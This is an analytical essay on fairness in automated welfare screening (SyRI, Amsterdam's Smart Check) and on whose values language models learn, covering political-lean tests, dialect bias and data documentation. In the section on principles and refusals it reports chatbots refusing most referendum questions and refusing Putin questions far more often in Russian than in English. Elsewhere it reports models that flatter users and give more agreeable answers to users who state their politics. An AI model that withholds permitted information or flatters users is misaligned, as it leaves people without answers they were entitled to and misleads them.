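Even good hearings can leave the cause of an error in place. The Australian tribunals corrected individual debts, a first-order repair in Dotson's terms, but the department kept sending the same faulty notices to other people. Many recipients never appealed, and those with the least time, money or confidence were probably the least likely to. Someone should therefore be required to count successful appeals, look for a common cause and suspend the program if there is one. In South Africa, two organisations and their lawyers had to go to court to change what counts as income.

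### SyRI and the EU AI Act

The best-known court ruling on secrecy in such systems concerns SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch program. It let public bodies combine data on matters such as work, benefits, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud, and they used it in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

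The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. It objected that the state would not disclose the risk model or the indicators, and did not have to tell people that the system had flagged them. Those people could not defend themselves, and the court could not check whether the system discriminated. The court also could not verify the state's assurance that SyRI did not use self-learning methods, but it found the secrecy unacceptable either way. The state did not appeal. The ruling ended SyRI, although parliament could still pass a more transparent law.

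The EU's AI Act instead regulates the technology. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, register it, tell people when it is used in decisions about them, and assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it. Anyone significantly harmed by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision.

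These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Under the original act, public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply.

The act also leaves out software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to a European Robodebt. The EU's older data protection law would partly make up for this by restricting decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, it generally gives the person a right to human intervention, to put their case and to contest the result. An agency could try to avoid that law by having an official approve each debt. The claimant would then need the agency's records to establish whether the official had listened to anyone.

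## A careful attempt: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Amsterdam set out to avoid the failures of Rotterdam and the Dutch tax authority. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model for deciding which welfare applications staff should investigate. The city tested the model for bias, consulted academics, welfare recipients and the firm Deloitte, and gave journalists the code on request. It dropped the project after a pilot in 2023, having spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of AI systems in public welfare and employment services are still few, so a case with this much published evidence is valuable.

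In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home without warning. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over this screening, flag fewer people and find more applications with errors. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

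### Inputs, label and threshold

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the application merited investigation, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

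The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. That is a looser standard than fraud, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Any bias in their judgements would affect both the model and the tests of its accuracy.

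More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in practice. Everyone in the training data had already been under investigation. The model could therefore learn to distinguish suspects with a problem from suspects without one, but its training data included hardly any information about ordinary applicants.

### Counting wrongful flags

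The city decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of all the people in each group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. The city's measure is practical because an agency can calculate it without investigating anyone the model didn't flag.

The first four rows of the table are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, and the last two follow from them.

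| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Base rate | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| False negative rate | 40.8% | 55.6% |

The base rates come from dividing the second row by the third. The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, or 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. So 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation (17.68 ÷ 43.88), and the other 59.7% did.

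The choice of measure changes how large the disparity looks. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who did not merit investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged. The second comparison matters most to an applicant who has filled in the form correctly.

Lighthouse Reports does not say beside these figures which dataset they describe. They could come from the past investigations that the city used to train and test the model, or from the "pre-pilot", in which the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 without consequences for the applicants. The table probably describes the past investigations, and so people who were already under suspicion. Its base rates would be hard to believe for the pre-pilot, because they would mean that half of all applicants merited investigation when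 caseworkers flagged about 7%. The 29% disparity is close to the 30% that Lighthouse Reports gives for the pre-pilot, but the two datasets may have produced similar disparities.

That affects the false discovery rate, the only one of the four published measures on which Dutch applicants did worse. Suppose that 7% of each group merited investigation and that the false positive and false negative rates stayed the same. The model would flag 45% of non-Dutch applicants and 27% of Dutch ones. About nine in ten of those flags would be wrong (91% for non-Dutch applicants and 89% for Dutch ones), so Dutch applicants would no longer do worse. Ordinary applicants are probably easier to clear than past suspects, so these numbers are too pessimistic. Still, they show how a threshold that works on data where half the cases are labelled positive can flag far too many people in practice.

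### Reweighting the training data

In the pre-pilot, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

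The developers tried to correct only the bias by nationality. They used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. For example, if staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants investigation-worthy, the developers could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases. They would do the reverse for Western applicants, counting each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Each group would then contribute 50 positive and 50 negative cases, so an input that merely hints at nationality would no longer help the model predict the label. The city's exact weights may have differed, but it adjusted them in these directions.

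Reweighting does not correct any label. If staff had wrongly labelled ten of the 60 non-Western applicants, the model would still learn from those ten mistakes, and each of the 50 correct labels would lose as much weight as each wrong one. To find the mistakes, someone would have to reopen the files and perhaps ask the applicants.

The reweighted model succeeded by the city's measure, wrongly flagging almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that disadvantage grew too.

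When base rates differ, Chouldechova's identity means that an imperfect model cannot close all the gaps at once, but such a model can still narrow all of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". Suppose an improved version of the original model correctly flagged another 60 in every 1,000 Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 20 fewer in every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

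| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 10.5 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.1 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| False negative rate | 14.8 | 2.1 |

A model can improve like this only with better information about individuals or better use of the information it already has. Reweighting gave Smart Check no new information and mainly shifted its errors from some people to others. A gain on one measure is most likely to worsen another when errors are shifted in this way. The worse result for parents was specific to this model and these data, and a different model might have avoided it.

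### The 2023 pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for the applicants. (The register dates the pilot to April–July, Lighthouse Reports to June–August.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs, and its bias reversed.

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
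|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, pre-pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain the excess flags and would have been easy to fix. It has no simple explanation for the reversal. Chance may have played a part. If the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, a 22% difference would mean 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in five even if the model treated both sexes alike. If the model wrongly flagged 20%, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The staff who reviewed the flags also decided which ones were wrong, so a change in their judgement could look like a change in the model.

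Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and refine it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

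The city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still contains the outdated claim that it assesses applications better than staff do and treats people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### What the recipients' council objected to

The people Smart Check would screen were officially represented by the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" one member, Anke van der Vliet, told the reporters whose account the Pulitzer Center republished.

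In response, the city reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 applications the model later scored in the pilot would have been fraudulent. The council then withdrew from the project, and the city went on to the pre-pilot and the pilot.

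The council influenced which variables the model used, but not whether the city would use it to look for suspects. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), published on the city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, summarised the council's part as "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That is true of the variables, but the summary does not mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

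De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and its members feared another scandal. Some of them may well have been afraid, but their letter made an argument about rights and proportion, and pointing to their feelings doesn't answer it.

A city can have good reasons to overrule an advisory committee, which has no veto. Amsterdam knew that its existing process sent many people through pointless investigations, and it planned a pilot that it could stop. Its position would have been stronger if elected representatives had weighed the committee's objection. Yet members of the city council learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing the city council rather than asking it to decide.

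Amsterdam's audit office raised the same problem. According to Bagchi's *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (2025), a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the auditors examined how Smart Check was developed and found that the city's executive was not making the hard decisions about whether to use certain algorithms, although these were political choices. The executive replied in October 2023, after the pilot had ended. In *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), it agreed that high-risk algorithms should come to it for approval and promised to discuss with the city council how far it could rule out bias.

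### What officials say they learned

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator who worked on the project, said in 2025 that starting with such a complicated system had perhaps been unfortunate, and that the time for using AI in this way may not have come yet. His answer on whether the city would evaluate applicants with AI again was "Niente, zero, nada."

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was less comfortable with the decision to stop, because the city went back to using caseworkers its own analysis had found to be biased. He is right that going back to them was also a choice. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but, by mid-2025, had postponed it several times. Van der Vliet was not surprised to hear that the old process discriminated, and said her group had always maintained that it did. She may have meant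 a somewhat different bias from the one the city measured, since the city found that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others.

Abandoning a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine what replaces it, or act on what they find. At UWV, the national employee benefits agency, the fraud unit fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to an internal analysis. The agency's board had the analysis from December 2025, but it became public only when journalists reported it in October 2026 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*).

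### Could better statistics have answered the council?

Better statistics could have answered part of the objection. The council feared discrimination, and a larger pilot could have shown more reliably whether the model discriminated. Statistics could also have helped show whether the screening was proportionate. If Smart Check had flagged 4% of applicants where caseworkers flagged 7%, and had found just as many serious errors, fewer people would have been investigated. The answer to Van der Vliet's question about advantage or disadvantage would then have been partly favourable.

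Even that evidence would have been hard to get. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Dividing 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands makes 24 groups of about 67 people each. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of them, each group would have only six or seven wrongful flags, too few for the city to distinguish bias from chance.

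Other evidence suggests that accuracy would not have satisfied everyone. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept AI decisions in exchange for shorter waits. Many British participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI was equally fast and accurate, and the option to appeal to a person changed little. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. These were hypothetical choices in other countries, but the results give officials good reason not to guess what recipients think.

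The council objected mainly to the city's purpose, which error rates cannot assess. Van der Vliet and other advocates considered other problems more urgent: benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in circumstances, and the city's distrust of recipients. A city spokesperson partly agreed about the distrust, but blamed national law, which obliges municipalities to punish. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them now, according to van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*.

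A complete ban would also rule out any model that spared people investigations. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model would make mistakes too, and might raise some of the same privacy worries, but a wrong flag would usually lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

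## Values: whose preferences language models learn

The people Smart Check would screen knew what they were objecting to, because it did a single job for one city. Chatbots answer questions about marriage, religion, politics and work for users all over the world, few of whom know whose idea of a good answer shaped the replies.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train it to imitate sample answers. In the next stage, preference learning, annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

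The preferences a language model learns may come from only a few people. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that made the method standard. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ziems and colleagues add that annotators often apply values chosen by someone with power over them, such as a project manager or the client.

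Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to rank things from paired comparisons. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards for answers A and B, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Training adjusts the rewards until the probabilities fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose a 24-year-old woman asks a chatbot what to do about parents who object to the man she wants to marry. The chatbot could advise her to follow her own wishes (answer A) or to give her family's judgement serious weight (answer B). If 60% of annotators prefer A and 40% prefer B, the formula gives a difference in reward of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

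The difference would also be 0.41 if every annotator were undecided and chose A six times in ten. The reward is therefore the same whether a population is divided between two moral outlooks or made up of undecided people.

The next step turns this modest lead into near-unanimity. Developers usually train the model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the earlier model gave A and B equally often, the best policy gives A over B at odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty.

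| Weight of the penalty (β) | How often the trained model gives answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% |

A model optimised hard on this reward gives A to everyone, including the 40% who think it is bad advice. This can happen without anyone disliking their outlook. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula and has the same tendency.

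The example leaves out two things that can help. A reward model scores an answer together with the question, so if the woman mentions that her family arranges marriages and that she values the custom, B may score higher. Annotators might also prefer a third answer that sets out both considerations and asks what matters to her. The people who lose most are those who hold the minority view without saying so and get a model that picks a side without asking.

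### Principles, refusals and the language of the text

Preference learning may get more of the blame than it deserves. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through training and found that they are mostly set in the earlier stage, when models imitate sample answers. Preference learning on common datasets changes them little, but it can change them a great deal when the data strongly favour one stance. When the chosen answers took the "oppose" side on abortion, direct preference optimisation raised the probability of such answers by 68 percentage points, PPO by 35 and SimPO by 7. So the engineer who picks the training method also affects how strongly a model adopts a preference.

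Companies also write down the values they want models to learn. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers according to written principles, replacing much of the annotators' work. Readers can inspect and dispute published principles more easily than thousands of annotators' individual choices. The company still chooses the principles, though some developers have experimented with asking the public.

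Refusal rules can block a topic entirely. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Joel Barmettler (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro how it would vote in Swiss referendums, and it refused 98% of the questions in the main version of the test. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Google's chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Declining to vote seems a reasonable form of neutrality, but it is much harder to defend refusing Russian speakers information that English speakers can get.

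The language and origin of the training text matter too. Abiri and Towfigh argue that a religious school that adopts AI-assisted lessons also imports secular Western reasoning as the default. They don't measure how often this happens, but their example illustrates that a group can be outside a model's defaults without being poor or politically weak.

### Asking models for their opinions

Researchers have mostly measured a model's values by giving it opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 American survey questions and compared nine models with 60 demographic groups. They measured how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale of options to match a group's. Suppose a group answers "a lot", "some" and "none" in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model's shares are 90%, 10% and 0%. To match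 the group, 20% of the model's answers must move one step and another 20% must move two, an average of 0.6 steps per answer. The largest possible average is two steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.7.

Models trained with human feedback expressed opinions closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than earlier models did. One model's answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%, a level of agreement that no real group of Democrats would show. The groups whose views the models reflected worst included people over 65 and widowed people.

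GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), extended the method to 2,556 questions from international surveys. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak it.

Both projects compare a model with people who never used it. For the PRISM dataset (2024), by contrast, Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries rate 21 models in live conversations, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. With such data, a developer could find out whether the 40% in the marriage example came mostly from particular communities, which can't be seen from an ordinary reward. The conversations were almost all in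 English, so PRISM contains little about people who don't speak it.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) warns that models may have seen the published answers to these aging question sets, so it adds 250 questions from polls held in October and November 2026, after the tested models were trained. It tests whether models can predict what the public will say, not whose views they express. A model could predict conservative opinion perfectly and still write from a liberal point of view by default.

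Newer tests of models' own positions usually find that they lean left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several turns, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not clearly different from zero.

The size of the lean depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight models in 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other conditions. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but phrasing, language and format all changed the scores substantially. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free text on the same issues and found that they fell on the same side of the political scale only 70.6% of the time, when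 about 50% would be expected by chance. Models also adapted strongly to users who stated their politics, and much less to other facts about them. Users who say they are conservative may therefore get more agreeable answers, which could be fair treatment or flattery.

However, Barmettler cites a 2026 study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing explained under 2%. These tests may be better at ranking models than at determining where any one model stands.

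### Swiss votes and American presidents

A recent test compares language models' abstract opinions with their concrete decisions. Barmettler gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or no on each.

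On the referendums, most of the eight models that answered agreed most with the centre and centre-right. On the questionnaire, they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, whether the proposals were progressive or conservative. Some models' answers varied a lot by language. Mistral's answers were consistent across the four national languages only half the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

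The apparent centrism may come partly from memorisation. GPT-5.4 matched the real outcome in 47 of 48 votes, and most of those outcomes were probably in its training data. A model that had memorised the results would look centrist because centrist parties are often on the winning side. The two tests also used different answer scales. Still, the result is a reason to doubt predictions of a model's behaviour that rely on a questionnaire alone.

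Barmettler also found that leading models agreed with one another on 92.3% of the questionnaire, by the study's measure, compared with 88.6% for politicians within a single party. This bears more directly on exclusion, because a person who dislikes one chatbot's outlook may not find a very different one by switching.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) found similar agreement on American politics. For 30 days in September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations from three companies scored 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. The average score was +2.65 for Barack Obama's actions, +2.04 for Joe Biden's, −0.67 for those of Donald Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs on the same day only about 4% of the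 time.

Trump's supporters will see bias in those numbers, and his opponents will think them accurate. The experiment can't show who is right, because there is no agreed answer to compare the scores with. Models trained on similar text can agree on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, also suggested the 40 actions. The lean isn't fixed, since Vasilyev cites another 2026 study in which the political answers of three leading chatbots drifted slightly to the right over 36 weeks.

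### Covert prejudice against a dialect

Asking a model for its opinions misses values that appear only in how it treats people. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. Without mentioning race, they showed models pairs of tweets such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real", and measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts the models associated with the writer.

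The models linked African American Language with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American Language and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American Language and 22.8% for standard English. Dialect alone can therefore change a model's decision, though the percentages don't predict real sentences because no court decides cases this way. Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing is a less likely explanation.

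When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the newer models gave only flattering adjectives. The average favourability of these open descriptions rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, whose training added human feedback, on a scale from −2 to 2. The favourability of the covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But the result fits the way developers collect preferences. Annotators readily mark down an openly racist answer, but they seldom see two answers that differ only because the user wrote in another dialect.

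In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) repeated the comparison on 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. All 19 were less likely to call a writer hireable when the text was in African American Language, by an average of 31 percentage points. Sixteen were also less likely to call the writer intelligent, and the average gap was 18 points. But when only a name signalled race, all 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names.

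Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that auditors look for, and job applications with swapped names are the best-known audit. That is plausible, though the study doesn't examine how any model was trained. It used only 35 pairs of texts, with dialect features added systematically, so the gaps may be larger than for ordinary speech. The largest gap, 77 points for "professional tone", is the weakest evidence of bias because it might reflect how employers usually react, but that wouldn't explain the gap for intelligence.

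In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate versions of tweets in two dialects, either separately or in pairs. The gaps in ratings generally grew when the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect often widened the gaps further. The researchers then trained one model to give both versions the same scores. This narrowed the gaps for some traits but widened them for others, especially in side-by-side comparisons.

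Users can't learn a model's impression of them by asking it. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three small models write messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly" or "illogical". They then posed as each user and asked the model for its impression. The answers matched the intended traits little better than chance, because the models nearly always gave compliments. A simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity identified the traits about 75% to 90% of the time, and the impressions it found helped to predict the quality of the models' replies.

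Reward models can reinforce the pattern. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language, often scored them lower, and steered conversations towards White Mainstream English. This is close to Dotson's first order of exclusion. A patient describing chest pain gives the same information in either dialect, so there is no good reason to give it less weight in one of them.

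### Writing help and lost friction

Models also affect how people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as a favourite food or festival, some with automatic suggestions. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used the base version. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came from the text the model supplied. Both experiments were small and used models that are now old.

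Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, explains why this might be a loss of knowledge as well as style. Ramsoomair borrows the philosopher José Medina's idea of epistemic friction, the productive tension between people who see things differently. On this view, misunderstandings are useful because they make people stop, ask what the other person meant, and sometimes discover that their shared words don't cover the case. A program that smooths every message removes these misunderstandings, so people grow complacent, assume they have understood each other, and leave the gaps in their shared vocabulary unfilled.

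If a writing assistant had quietly suggested a version of her article that left out her race and Patricia Williams had accepted it, she would have had no dispute with her law review, and its editors would never have had to question their rule.

Ramsoomair offers no measurements of lost friction and underrates the harm friction does, which falls mostly on people outside the dominant group. An immigrant whose landlord ignores her letters about damp because of their grammar gains nothing from the friction, and a polished letter may make him take her complaint seriously. A program that corrects the grammar without changing her account of the damp would serve her better.

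Ramsoomair responds to the suggestion that better training could preserve individual voices by arguing that models lack the lived experience needed to notice a missing concept. Ramsoomair instead proposes critical literacy, teaching people to question what these systems produce, and cites a programme that taught Black students to identify racial bias in tools such as ChatGPT and Grammarly. This may well help the students, but it leaves the people whom the tools serve worst responsible for correcting the tools' bias.

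### The complaint about "woke AI"

Many conservatives believe that AI companies build progressive values into their models and treat other views as errors. The concept of epistemic exclusion applies to conservatives too, because a group can win elections and still find its concepts missing from a chatbot's defaults. The poll results, the narrow pools of annotators and the similarity between models give the complaint some support.

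President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), describes diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and says it leads models to suppress or distort facts. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's output, though national security systems can be exempt (AGORA, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, 2025). The order covers government purchases and says the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). In October, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*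 (Harper, 2026) reported that the Defense Department had sent its purchasing officials instructions for carrying out the order.

The order's supporters can point to Google's Gemini, which produced historically false pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers in 2024 after Google instructed it to generate diverse images. Opponents can use the same example, which Abiri and Towfigh read as evidence that the model had an underlying majority default that Google had crudely tried to override. Both readings could be right.

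Critics reply that the order is not neutral either, since it singles out one ideology by name. A company that wants federal contracts has reason to worry more about offending this administration than about balance, and a later president could name a different ideology. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* objects that the order reverses President Biden's policy, which stressed that AI can reproduce inequality and that agencies must guard against unlawful discrimination. If officials treat work against discrimination as ideology, developers may stop looking for problems like the dialect gap.

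Neutrality is also hard to test. An agency would conclude that most leading models lean left if it used the Swiss questionnaire, but that the same models are centrist if it used the referendums. Truth-seeking is easier to apply, because there is often evidence about what is true, but it can conflict with neutrality when one party denies a well-established fact. A model that took a position between the parties would then satisfy neutrality but violate truth-seeking.

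### Which exclusions have a good reason?

Excluding a view counts as epistemic exclusion only if it is unwarranted, so a developer whose model disfavours a view needs a reason that would persuade someone who doesn't share the developer's politics.

Evidence is a legitimate reason for a model to reject a claim. A model can decline to agree that vaccines cause autism without wronging those who believe it, as long as it explains why and applies the same standard to falsehoods its developers find appealing. Serious harm to others is also a legitimate reason to refuse a request, and refusing to help someone poison a neighbour does not exclude anyone from shared knowledge.

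Popularity among annotators is a much weaker reason to favour an answer when the question is moral. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer about family and marriage, that does not show that the other 40% are mistaken. An observant Muslim or Catholic who asks what her faith teaches about divorce should get an account that informed believers would recognise, even if most annotators would have preferred something more secular. Equally, a gay teenager who asks whether there is something wrong with him should not be given one church's teaching as the general truth. A model can meet both requirements, because the first person asked about a tradition and the second did not.

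But presenting every view is not always fair. A woman who says her husband beats her and asks whether she should stay needs help getting safe, not a survey of opinions on a wife's duties. The danger to her justifies putting some values first, and developers should be open about doing so.

The covert prejudice against African American Language has no comparable justification, since a person's dialect is not evidence of guilt or low intelligence. Yet a ban on intentionally encoded judgements would not cover it, because as far as anyone knows no developer intended it. The ban also would not cover much of what conservatives complain about, if the lean comes from the available text and from annotators who honestly chose the answers they liked.

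## Inclusive data practice: documentation, participation and community control

If much of a model's slant comes from the text its developers could get and the annotators they happened to hire, one remedy is to change who supplies the text and labels and who decides how to use them. Developers can document where their data came from, but this leaves every decision with them. They can go further by inviting the people affected to help collect the data or write the rules. The most far-reaching option is for a community to keep its own data and decide who may use it.

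### Documentation

In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text or speech. A data statement explains why the collectors chose the material, which variety of the language it contains, and who the speakers and annotators were. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes similar documentation for any dataset, modelled on the datasheets that come with electronic components. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) outlines the questions in a datasheet, including who created the dataset and on whose behalf, what is missing from it, and which tasks it should not be used for.

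Answers like these would have been useful in Rotterdam. An official who knew how few young people were in the welfare model's training data would have had reason to doubt the model's high scores for young people.

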